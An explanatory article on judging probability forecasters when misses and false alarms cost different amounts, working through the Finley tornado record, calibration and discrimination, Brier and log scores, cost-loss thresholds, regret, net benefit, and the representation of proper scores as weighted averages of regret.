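# Choosing Forecasters and Risk Assessors When Errors Carry Unequal Costs

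## What is being judged when forecasters are compared?

Forecast evaluation means comparing forecasts with what later happened, to learn how good they were and whose to use next time. Meteorologists, who call it verification, were arguing about it before 1900. Economists, doctors, machine-learning researchers and the organisers of public forecasting tournaments have since adopted much of their method.

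The disagreement was mostly about what makes a forecast good. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau, reported an existing complaint that the forecasts that score best on an accepted measure may not be the most useful. The meteorologist Allan Murphy later distinguished a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much it helps somebody make a better decision. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but almost no value.

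In the simplest case, a forecaster states the probability of an event, and a decision-maker uses it to choose between taking a precaution and waiting. The event then either happens or doesn't. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) gives the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. The city's decision threshold is 60%, the probability above which it judges acting better than waiting.

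### Four outcomes, and a guard who is nearly always right

Two actions and two states of the world make four possible outcomes. The numbers below come from the working group's invented year of daily rain forecasts.

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 120 |
| No warning | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

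A false alarm is a warning or precaution for an event that does not happen. A miss is an event that happens without a warning or precaution. The share correct is the fraction of all calls that were right, here (82 + 222)/365, or 83%. The detection rate is the fraction of events that had a warning, here 82/105, or 78%. The base rate is how often the event happens, here on 105 of 365 days, or 29%.

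In everyday writing, "hit rate" usually means the share of forecasts that were correct, but meteorologists use it for the detection rate. False alarms can also be measured in two ways. This forecaster's 38 false alarms are 32% of the warnings but only 15% of the dry days, so a critic could cite the first figure and a defender the second.

A forecaster who predicted dry weather every day that year would have been right on 260 days, or 71% of the time, without checking the weather. The same strategy is even more accurate when the event is rarer. In a well-known parable, a security guard works in a building that hardly anybody would want to rob. He investigates each noise at first, but it is always the wind, so he stops checking and reports every time that nothing is wrong. If one noise in a thousand is a robber, he is right 99.9% of the time, but his detection rate is zero. His report is the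 same whether or not there is a robber, so the owner learns nothing from it. An owner who treats it as new evidence is even worse off, because he becomes more confident that the building is safe than the base rate justifies.

Compare a colleague who gets up for 50 of the thousand noises, the robber's among them. She makes 49 false alarms, so she is right 95.1% of the time and loses to the guard on share correct. She is also the only one of the two who catches anybody. (Whether one robber is worth 49 wasted walks depends on what the walks and the robbery cost.)

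*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, warns that a model screening for a rare condition can be right about most patients by calling all of them healthy, yet have no clinical value. Machine-learning researchers still often judge models by their share of correct answers. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, this was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers, and more than half of the papers used it. They used a language model to read the papers, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. The measure treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which, as Flores and colleagues point out, would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally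 bad.

### Calibration and discrimination

A yes-or-no call also leaves out much of what a forecaster may know. Someone who thinks rain is 51% likely and someone who thinks it is 99% likely both say "rain". When forecasters state probabilities, they can be judged on two qualities, and it is easy to have one without the other.

Three forecasters each give the chance of a storm on the same 100 days, 20 of which have one. Anna says 20% every day. Ben says 80% on 20 of the days and 5% on the other 80. Storms occur on 16 of his 80% days and 4 of his 5% days. Carla reads the same signs as Ben, but she says 8% when he says 80%, and 0.5% when he says 5%.

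Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events given a 10% chance, for example, should happen about one time in ten. Anna's calibration is perfect, since storms came on 20 of the 100 days to which she gave 20%. Ben's is also perfect, since storms came on 16 of the 20 days to which he gave 80% and 4 of the 80 days to which he gave 5%. Carla's is very poor, since storms came on 80% of the days to which she gave 8%.

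Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure is called the c statistic or the area under the ROC curve. To calculate it here, we pair every stormy day with every calm day and find the fraction of pairs in which the stormy day got the higher probability, counting a tie as half. Anna gives stormy and calm days the same probability, so she has no discrimination and scores 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. Ben and Carla both score 0.875, so they discriminate well and equally.

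Anna's forecasts, like those of anyone who quotes the long-run average, are calibrated but don't discriminate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such forecasts are calibrated by construction. Carla's forecasts discriminate but aren't calibrated, a fault Brier also found in real forecasts. He tabulated 85 rain forecasts and saw a relation between the stated probabilities and the frequency of rain, but still concluded that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

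The fault can cause harm if nobody corrects it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the ranking of patients would stay the same, and so would the c statistic. But a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

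A listener who has Carla's record can multiply her forecasts by ten to match Ben's, but nobody can correct Anna's, because her forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. This is why Loveday and colleagues treat discrimination as a measure of the performance that a forecaster could reach after recalibration. Recalibration does require a record with enough events to show how much to adjust the forecasts.

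### Scores that leave no reason to shade the truth

Comparing Anna, Ben and Carla with a single number requires a scoring rule, a formula that takes the stated probability and the outcome and gives a penalty. (Some writers flip the sign and give rewards; here lower is better.) Many sensible-looking formulas encourage forecasters to announce something other than what they think. Brier worried that forecasters would do this by studying the score instead of the weather, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system".

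Let p be the probability that a forecaster states, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the penalty for each forecast is the distance between p and y. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a storm is 30%, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she says 0%, she expects a penalty of only 0.30, so this score gives her a reason to misreport what she believes.

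A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. The share of forecasts that are correct, counting every probability above 50% as a "yes", is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but reports of 1% and 49% receive the same score, so forecasters have no incentive to distinguish between them.

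Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. In the notation that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the squared error of the probability:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

Log score = −log p if the event happens, and −log(1 − p) if it does not

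A forecaster's result is the average score over all their forecasts. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern one. On that scale his ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant 30%, the actual frequency of rain on those ten occasions, would have scored 0.42. The log score goes back to a talk Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society in 1951, reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), in which he suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates.

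That the Brier score favours honesty takes two lines to prove. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. Then the penalty she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what she states, and (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating q.

The forecaster who believes the chance is 30% now expects a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 0%, so she is no longer tempted to say 0%. The average scores for the three storm forecasters, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

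| Forecaster | Probabilities given | c statistic | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% every day | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 80% or 5% | 0.875 | 0.070 | 0.26 |
| Carla | 8% or 0.5% | 0.875 | 0.175 | 0.62 |

Ben ranks first on both scores, as he should. Carla ranks below Anna, even though Anna knows nothing about any particular day. Both scores combine calibration with discrimination, and Carla's poor calibration hurts her scores more than her good discrimination helps them. She is still the better hire if whoever uses her forecasts can correct her probabilities with a calculation.

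The Brier and log scores treat extreme confidence differently. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier penalty of 1, the maximum for one forecast, but an infinite log penalty. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, because each rule implicitly makes assumptions about the costs of errors.

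A low penalty does not prove skill either. If the guard puts 0% on a robber at each of his thousand noises, his average Brier score is 0.001, which looks much better than Ben's 0.070. The working group notes that in weather forecasting, too, the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill. Propriety means that forecasters cannot expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs, but those beliefs may still be uninformative. Forecasters can be compared fairly only if they faced the same questions.

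### Estimating a probability and deciding when to act

The forecaster estimates how likely an event is. Somebody still has to decide how high that probability must be before acting, which is a separate job because it requires knowing what the decision-maker stands to lose. This threshold is low when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

Van Calster and colleagues insist that in medicine the threshold should come from medical rather than statistical arguments. For the ADNEX model, a common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery once the probability of malignancy reaches 10%, but clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%. A patient whose estimate is 25% would therefore get advanced surgery from some of them and conservative surgery from others. Clinicians who disagree about the threshold can still all want the model to be calibrated, so that about 25%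 of patients with a 25% estimate have a malignancy.

Ben's forecasts show what goes wrong when the two jobs are confused. If the city with the fireworks acts when his forecast is above 60%, it acts on 20 days, with 16 hits, 4 false alarms, 4 misses and a share correct of 92%. A user who acts on the same forecasts above 3% acts every day, so she has no misses, but she has 80 false alarms and a share correct of 20%. A two-by-two table describes a forecaster together with a threshold, so anyone who uses it to grade the forecaster alone may be grading the user's caution instead.

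A bare "yes" or "no" is a poor forecast because the forecaster has already picked a probability threshold, often without saying which, and a user with different stakes cannot undo the choice. The working group allows that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when missing one would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no warning with one kind of user, because it amounts to setting a low threshold on the user's behalf. Inflating a probability, however, misleads users who set their own thresholds. A forecaster who believes the chance of fog is 5% but says 30% as a precaution helps an airport that would not have acted at 5%, but misleads everyone else, including an airport that had already lowered its threshold to allow for the danger.

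## How much is a forecast worth when the costs of errors are known?

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He said whether conditions in each district would be favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next 8 hours (16 for some May forecasts). When he checked his results, he counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) corrects a misprint in Finley's monthly figures and adds them up in one table.

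| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No warning | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Compared with that forecaster, Finley made one fewer error for each hit and one more for each false alarm, which left him with 44 more errors overall. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle later called Finley's percentage "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations".

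Finley's critics agreed that the share of correct forecasts was the wrong measure but disagreed about what should replace it. Gilbert divided the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, which gives 0.23, or 0.22 after an adjustment for lucky guesses. Doolittle got 0.14 with one formula and 0.36 with another. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a web page from an Australian weather research centre, adds an odds ratio of about 45, which means that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after a tornado warning as without one. The page mistakenly describes this ratio as the odds that a warning would be a hit and not a false alarm, which were 28 to 72.

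All of these figures measure how closely the warnings corresponded to the tornadoes. They don't account for the cost of a tornado or a false alarm, so they can't show whether anyone should have acted on the warnings.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce took up that question in November 1884, in a short paper in *Science*. He first offered a measure of his own. Suppose that an infallible forecaster made some fraction of the forecasts and somebody guessing at random made the rest. The fraction that would reproduce Finley's table is the detection rate minus the share of tornado-free cases that had a warning, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52. Peirce then put prices on the outcomes. Let g be the gain from a correct warning and k the cost of a false alarm. His formula, which *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* reproduces in a study of breast radiotherapy, is

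average profit per forecast = (g × hits − k × false alarms) / number of forecasts.

For Finley this is (28g − 72k)/2,803. A forecaster who never warns earns zero, so Finley does better whenever g is more than about 2.6 (72/28) times k. Murphy thinks this may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. Six years later Nichols, another of the disputants, concluded that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast, because much more is at stake with a tornado.

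### When a precaution is worth its cost

The cost-loss model derives the gain from a correct warning, which Peirce's formula takes as given, from two simpler quantities, the cost C of a precaution and the loss L that the precaution prevents. Flores and colleagues trace the model to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings and note that Thompson and Brier used it in 1955. The model has four outcomes.

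| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Wait | L | 0 |

Suppose that the event has probability p. The precaution costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, which is the same as

p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the cost ratio, c, and in this model it is also the decision threshold. If moving equipment out of a basement costs $500 and a flood would destroy $10,000 worth of it, c is 0.05, and the owner should move the equipment whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 5%. Only the ratio matters, so a company weighing a $5 million precaution against a $100 million loss should act at the same probability and prefer the same forecaster. The ratio has to lie between 0 and 1 for a forecast to affect the decision, because a free precaution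 is always worth taking and one that costs more than the loss never is.

People often state the stakes as how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which gives a slightly different formula for the threshold. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* treats missing a cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. If instead the loss were four times the cost of the precaution, the threshold would be 1/4, or 25%. The two differ because someone who knew the event was coming would still have paid C, so a miss costs only L − C more than the right decision. At a ratio of 100 to 1 the thresholds are nearly equal (0.99% and 1.00%), but at 2 to 1 they are 33% and 50%.

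A user who took a precaution at each of Finley's warnings would have paid for 100 precautions and suffered 23 losses, at a total cost of 100C + 23L. A user who never took one would have suffered all 51 losses, at a cost of 51L. Following Finley therefore saves 28L − 100C, which is positive when C/L is below 0.28. This agrees with Peirce's result, since in the cost-loss model g is L − C and k is C.

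The lower limit is 23/2,703, or about 0.0085. When C/L is below this, taking the precaution every time, for 2,803C, is cheaper than following Finley. Both limits are frequencies from the table, where tornadoes followed 28% of the warnings and 0.85% of the forecasts without one. Finley's forecasts were worth having only when C/L was between these limits; otherwise, a user did better by doing the same thing every day. The difference between the limits, 0.27, is a measure of skill that Murphy attributes to the meteorologist Clayton (1927).

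The limit of 0.28 is an average over very different months. Tornadoes followed 6 of Finley's 43 warnings in March and 11 of his 25 in April, so a user with a cost ratio of 0.4 would have lost money by acting on his warnings in March and made a little in April. With so few events, some of that difference may be luck. Finley also complained that his network of observers was too sparse, so some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

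A bigger problem is that the 28% is the chance of a tornado somewhere in a district, and only 18 districts covered half the country. That figure would suit somebody responsible for a whole district, but a family deciding whether to spend the night in the cellar faced a far smaller chance of being hit. Curtis, who joined the debate after Finley, recognized in 1887 that a larger warning area includes more tornadoes but may be less useful, because it alarms many more people for each one who benefits.

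### Two forecasters, ranked by what they cost

The same arithmetic can rank forecasters. Suppose A and B face the same 1,000 cases, and the event happens in 20 of them. A rarely warns and is usually right when he does, while B warns often and catches nearly every event. A precaution costs the user C = 5 and prevents a loss of L = 100.

| Policy | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Share correct | Precautions | Losses | Total cost |
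|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 8 | 2 | 12 | 98.6% | 50 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| Follow B | 18 | 100 | 2 | 89.8% | 590 | 200 | 790 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 20 | 98.0% | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always act | 20 | 980 | 0 | 2.0% | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

A user who follows B pays 460 less than one who follows A, even though B makes 102 errors and A makes 14. B's 100 false alarms waste 500 on precautions, which is as much as five misses cost, but B has ten fewer misses than A.

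The ranking depends on the cost ratio. Following A costs 10C + 12L and following B costs 118C + 2L. These are equal when 10L = 108C, or C/L = 0.093. A user who switches from A to B takes 108 more precautions and avoids 10 more losses, so the switch saves money if each precaution costs less than 10/108 of a loss. If the precaution cost 20 instead of 5, A's total would be 1,400 and B's would be 2,560, which is worse than having no forecaster.

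Comparing each forecaster with the two fixed policies gives the best choice at every cost ratio.

| Cost ratio C/L | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | Always act |
| 0.002 to 0.093 | Follow B |
| 0.093 to 0.80 | Follow A |
| Above 0.80 | Never act |

A is the cheapest choice over most of the scale, but B may still be the better forecaster for most people. If the event is a disaster and the precaution is cheap, all the users may fall in the bottom tenth of the scale, where B costs less.

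The table of costs also shows what the forecasts are worth in money. Without a forecaster, this user's cheapest policy is never to act, which costs 2,000. Using A's forecasts would save her 750 of that, and using B's would save 1,210, so she should pay up to 0.75 per case for A's forecasts or 1.21 for B's. With a perfect forecaster, she would pay for only 20 precautions, at a total cost of 100, so no forecast of this event can be worth more than 1.90 per case to her.

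These prices assume that she would otherwise know only the base rate. Nichols objected to that assumption in 1890 and wanted to compare the official forecasts with what people could already predict from experience and the look of the sky. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, likewise counts only a forecast's incremental benefit as its value. If the user already has B, A is worth only what he adds to B, which could be nothing.

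### Regret, relative economic value and net benefit

Total cost is awkward for judging forecasters because it includes spending that nobody could have avoided. The 20 precautions that a perfect forecaster would recommend cost 100 whoever gives the advice. Regret leaves them out. It is the extra cost of acting on a forecast compared with acting on perfect foresight:

regret = C × false alarms + (L − C) × misses.

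For A this is 5 × 2 + 95 × 12 = 1,150, and for B it is 5 × 100 + 95 × 2 = 690. To compare users with different stakes, it helps to divide by L and by the number of cases n. Regret per case is then

R = c × (false alarms / n) + (1 − c) × (misses / n),

or 0.0115 for A and 0.0069 for B.

Meteorologists often use a relative measure instead. Loveday and colleagues list relative economic value, for which they cite a 2000 paper by Richardson, among the measures that researchers apply to thunderstorm forecasts. It is the share of the possible saving that a forecaster achieves:

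V = (cost of best fixed policy − cost with forecaster) / (cost of best fixed policy − cost with perfect foresight).

The best fixed policy is the cheaper of always acting and never acting. For A, V is (2,000 − 1,250)/(2,000 − 100) = 0.39, and for B it is (2,000 − 790)/(2,000 − 100) = 0.64. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who only matches the best fixed policy scores 0, and one whose forecasts lead to higher costs than that policy scores below 0.

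V is highest for a user whose cost ratio equals the base rate. That user does equally badly under both fixed policies, and so has the most to gain from a forecaster. For that user, V equals Peirce's first measure. Finley's score of 0.52, which Peirce calculated without using any costs, is therefore the largest share of the possible saving that any user could have got from Finley's warnings.

Medical researchers arrived at a third measure. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 because calibration and discrimination say little directly about clinical value, while a full analysis of every consequence is too unwieldy for routine use. Their method requires only the threshold probability, which is the medical name for the decision threshold. It then calculates

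net benefit = (hits / n) − (false alarms / n) × c/(1 − c).

This is Peirce's average profit divided by g, the gain from one hit, so the result is in units of hits. At a threshold of 5%, c/(1 − c) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel one hit. Per 1,000 cases, A's net benefit is 8 − 2/19 = 7.9 and B's is 18 − 100/19 = 12.7. B is therefore worth as much to the user as a forecaster who caught 12.7 events with no false alarms. A decision curve plots the net benefit at a range of thresholds, next to the results of treating everybody and treating nobody.

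Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit and regret are two forms of the same quantity:

net benefit = base rate − R/(1 − c).

When never acting has a lower expected cost than always acting, relative economic value (V) equals net benefit divided by the base rate. For B, that is 0.0127/0.02 = 0.64.

| Policy (C = 5, L = 100) | Regret | Relative economic value | Net benefit per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
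| Perfect foresight | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Follow B | 690 | 0.64 | 12.7 |
| Follow A | 1,150 | 0.39 | 7.9 |
| Never act | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Always act | 4,900 | −1.58 | −31.6 |

All three measures rank forecasters the same way on the same cases and at the same cost ratio, so the choice among them is mostly about presentation. However, they can be misread in different ways. For example, a positive net benefit shows only that a forecaster beats never acting. When the cost ratio is below the base rate, always acting also beats never acting, so a forecaster can have a positive net benefit and still do no better than always acting.

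A and B made yes-or-no calls, but with probability forecasts, the user's threshold determines both which cases get a warning and the penalty for a false one. The three storm forecasters from the previous section covered 100 days with 20 storms. Suppose a user has C = 10 and L = 100. Anna says 20% every day, which is above the user's 10% threshold, so the user always acts and pays 1,000. With Ben's forecasts, the user acts on 20 days, misses 4 storms, and pays 600. Carla ranks the days as Ben does but never goes above 8%, so a user who takes her probabilities at face value never acts and pays 2,000, which gives Carla a relative economic value of −1.25. A user who knew her record would act whenever she said more than 1%, and would pay 600, the same as Ben's user.

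Net benefit is useful when the usual measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that estimate a man's risk of having prostate cancer before a biopsy. One discriminates better, with a c statistic of 0.67 against 0.61, but is somewhat miscalibrated. There is no rule for how much calibration a clinic should give up for a gain of 0.06 in the c statistic. Net benefit avoids this problem because it counts the consequences of weaker discrimination and miscalibration in the same unit.

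### Share correct is the case where c is one half

If c = 1/2, the formula for regret per case becomes half the number of errors divided by n. It follows that

share correct = 1 − 2R.

For A, R is 0.5 × 14/1,000 = 0.007, and 1 − 2R is 0.986, which matches its 98.6% share correct. Ranking forecasters by share correct is therefore the same as ranking them by regret for a user whose precaution costs half the loss it prevents. That user should act only when the event is more likely than not. *Decision curve analysis revisited* makes the same point about medical decisions. It defines an overall net benefit that also credits correct decisions not to treat. At a threshold of one half, this equals the percentage of patients classified correctly minus the percentage classified wrongly.

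Some users have a cost ratio near one half, and for them the share of correct forecasts is the right measure. Finley's critics were right about these users: at c = 1/2, following his warnings costs as much as 73 tornado losses, and ignoring them costs as much as 51. But a ratio of one half is often absurd. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a miss may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Judging a screening test by its share of correct results amounts to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

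Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) to measure how often machine-learning researchers make this choice. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to record whether each paper involved a yes-or-no classifier and which performance measures it reported. They then used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reread the papers in which Haiku had found such a classifier, and checked a handful themselves.

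Among the papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported the share of cases classified correctly. At CHIL, 33.6% reported it and 78.8% reported the c statistic. Medical researchers at CHIL thus rely less on a measure that weights all errors equally, but the c statistic, which they report more often, does not measure calibration.

Flores and colleagues also found that few papers used strictly proper scores such as the Brier score, but their figures for this are less reliable. In one place they report that fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML used such scores, while in another the same two percentages seem to refer to the Brier score and the log score. The list of labels Haiku could use in its summary also had no entry for the Brier score or net benefit, so the survey may have missed some papers that reported them. The finding that share correct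 is common is much more reliable, because Haiku had a label for that measure and spot checks showed that it recorded it well.

### What the simple model leaves out

The cost-loss model assumes that a precaution prevents the whole loss, but sandbags may save only half the contents of a basement. If a precaution prevents a fraction r of the loss, acting pays when p exceeds C/(rL), so weaker protection raises the threshold. If r is one half in the example with A and B, the user loses 50 at every hit as well as 100 at every miss. Her total is 1,650 with A and 1,690 with B, so A now beats B with the same forecasts. Defining L as the loss that the precaution prevents corrects the model. The cost ratio is then 0.10, just above the crossing point at 0.093.

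The model also assumes that C is the same whether or not the event happens. A false alarm may cost more than a justified precaution, for instance because people trust the next warning less. The user can still calculate a threshold in such cases. If a is the extra cost of a needless precaution compared with waiting, and b is the extra cost of a miss compared with acting, the user should act when p exceeds a/(a + b). But Flores and colleagues warn that comparisons between users with different treatment costs are invalid when that cost depends on whether the event happens.

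Limited budgets change the problem more. So far the user could act as often as she liked, but a hospital has a fixed number of intensive-care beds. Suppose that she can take exactly K precautions and P events will happen. With h hits, she has K − h false alarms and P − h misses, and her regret (with L set to 1) is

c(K − h) + (1 − c)(P − h) = cK + (1 − c)P − h.

Since K and P are fixed, a forecaster can change only h. The cost ratio therefore no longer affects how forecasters rank, and the best forecaster is the one whose top K cases include the most events.

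A limited budget can reverse the verdict on A and B. If the user can afford only ten precautions, A's ten warnings catch 8 events. B gives 118 warnings and doesn't rank them by urgency, so the user has to pick ten at random and would catch 1.5 events on average. B becomes the cheaper choice only once the user can afford 74 precautions. If B ranked the cases or gave probabilities, it might be the better choice even with ten precautions, so a user with a tight budget has a particular reason to refuse plain yes-or-no warnings.

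The model also compares average costs, which suits a user who faces many small decisions. Somebody who could be ruined by a single loss has reason to act earlier. Suppose that she owns 110 in total, and that her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption in economics. With C = 5 and L = 100, a precaution leaves her with 105, while waiting leaves her with 110 or 10. She should act when

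p > log(110/105) / log(110/10) = 0.019.

Her threshold is 1.9%, although C/L is 5%. But risk aversion can also make a person want more evidence of danger before accepting a precaution, if the precaution is itself risky, as major surgery is.

Finally, a two-by-two table counts every event as equally bad. Hazen, another meteorologist in the Finley debate, complained in 1887 that the scoring ignored how many tornadoes had struck a district. Suppose 19 of the 20 events in the example cost 50 each and the last costs 1,050, so the average loss is still 100. If A's 8 hits include the large event and B's 18 do not, the user pays 650 with A and 1,690 with B, even though B catches more than twice as many events. When losses vary this much, the user needs a record of what each miss cost, or separate forecasts for events of different sizes.

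## How can forecasters be scored when the costs are unknown or differ between users?

A user who knows her cost ratio can rank forecasters by regret, but a public forecast has many users, and whoever picks the forecaster may not know their cost ratios. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, give the example of storm forecasts for a coastal town. A fisherman who sails into a storm may lose his equipment or his life, so he might stay ashore whenever the chance of a storm exceeds 25%. A restaurant owner who cuts her staff for a storm that never comes loses business, so she might cut staff only when the chance exceeds 75%. At a forecast of 50%, the fisherman would stay ashore and the restaurant owner would keep her full staff. If one forecaster is better for the fisherman and another for the restaurant owner, the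 town can't choose between them without deciding how much each user's regret should count.

Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of regrets over all decision thresholds, and the rules differ only in their weights. Anyone who ranks forecasters by such a rule has therefore chosen, usually without noticing, how much weight to give each threshold.

### Why a proper score is an average of regrets

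Take a user with decision threshold t, and set the loss that her precaution prevents to 1, so that the precaution costs t. She acts when the stated probability p exceeds t. Her regret from a single forecast, which statisticians call the elementary loss, is

- t if p > t and the event does not happen (a false alarm),
- 1 − t if p ≤ t and the event happens (a miss),
- 0 otherwise.

Now give each threshold a weight w(t), which may be zero but not negative, and add up the weighted regrets:

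S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ (elementary loss at t) × w(t) dt.

If the event does not happen, only the users with thresholds below p have acted needlessly. If it happens, only the users with thresholds of p or more have failed to act. The integral therefore becomes

S₀(p) = ∫₀ᵖ t w(t) dt if the event does not happen, and

S₁(p) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt if it does.

Any score built this way is proper. A forecaster who believes that the probability is q expects a penalty of (1 − q)S₀(p) + qS₁(p), and the slope of that penalty as she changes p is

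(1 − q) p w(p) − q (1 − p) w(p) = w(p)(p − q).

The slope is zero or negative when p is below q and zero or positive when p is above q, so she can't do better than to state q. If w is positive over every interval of thresholds, the rule is strictly proper.

The converse is the more surprising half. Start with any smooth proper score that gives a perfect forecast a penalty of zero. Since stating q must be best for someone who believes q, the slope of her expected penalty is zero there, so (1 − q)S₀′(q) = −qS₁′(q). Dividing both sides by q(1 − q) gives

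S₀′(q)/q = −S₁′(q)/(1 − q).

Writing w(q) for this common value and integrating gives the two formulas above. Anyone can therefore calculate the weights behind a proper score from its slope.

According to Flores and colleagues, Shuford, Albert and Massengill first characterised proper scores by an integral in 1966, and Savage interpreted the variable of integration as a rate of substitution in 1971. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) connected the integral to decisions with different cost ratios. Its method covers all proper scoring rules and all simple problems with two possible decisions. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) extended the result from forecasts of yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities, such as wind speed.

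### The weights behind the Brier and log scores

If every threshold has the same weight, w(t) = 1, the penalty for a forecast p is the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This penalty is p²/2 when the event does not happen and (1 − p)²/2 when it does, which is half the Brier score. Ben, the best of the three storm forecasters, had a Brier score of 0.070, so his users' average regret would be 0.035 if their thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

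Sources handle a factor of two in the Brier score differently, but the factor does not affect rankings. Ehm and colleagues set w(t) = 2 and get the full Brier score, which is the convention used here. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, set w(t) = 1 and call the result the Brier score. Flores and colleagues equate the Brier score with average regret in their main text, but include the factor in their appendix proof.

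For the log score, the weight is

w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)).

With this weight, the integrals give the log score's penalties, −log(1 − p) and −log p. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 101 at a threshold of 1%, about 25 times as much. This spreads the log score's weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, log(t/(1 − t)), so thresholds from 1% to 10% together have about as much weight as those from 50% to 92%. The total weight near zero is infinite, which is why giving 0% to an event that happens incurs an infinite penalty.

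Two forecasters who give an event 2% and 8% show what the weights do.

| Outcome | Score | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 8% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen | Brier | 0.0004 | 0.0064 | 0.006 |
| Event does not happen | Log | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Event happens | Brier | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.114 |
| Event happens | Log | 3.91 | 2.53 | 1.39 |

When the event happens, the 8% forecaster gains 19 times as much on the Brier score as she loses when it doesn't, and 22 times as much on the log score. She therefore beats the 2% forecaster if such events happen more than 5.0% of the time by the Brier score, or 4.4% by the log score. These break-even rates are close because the two forecasts lead to different actions only for users with thresholds between 2% and 8%. For a user with a 5% threshold, the middle of that range, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

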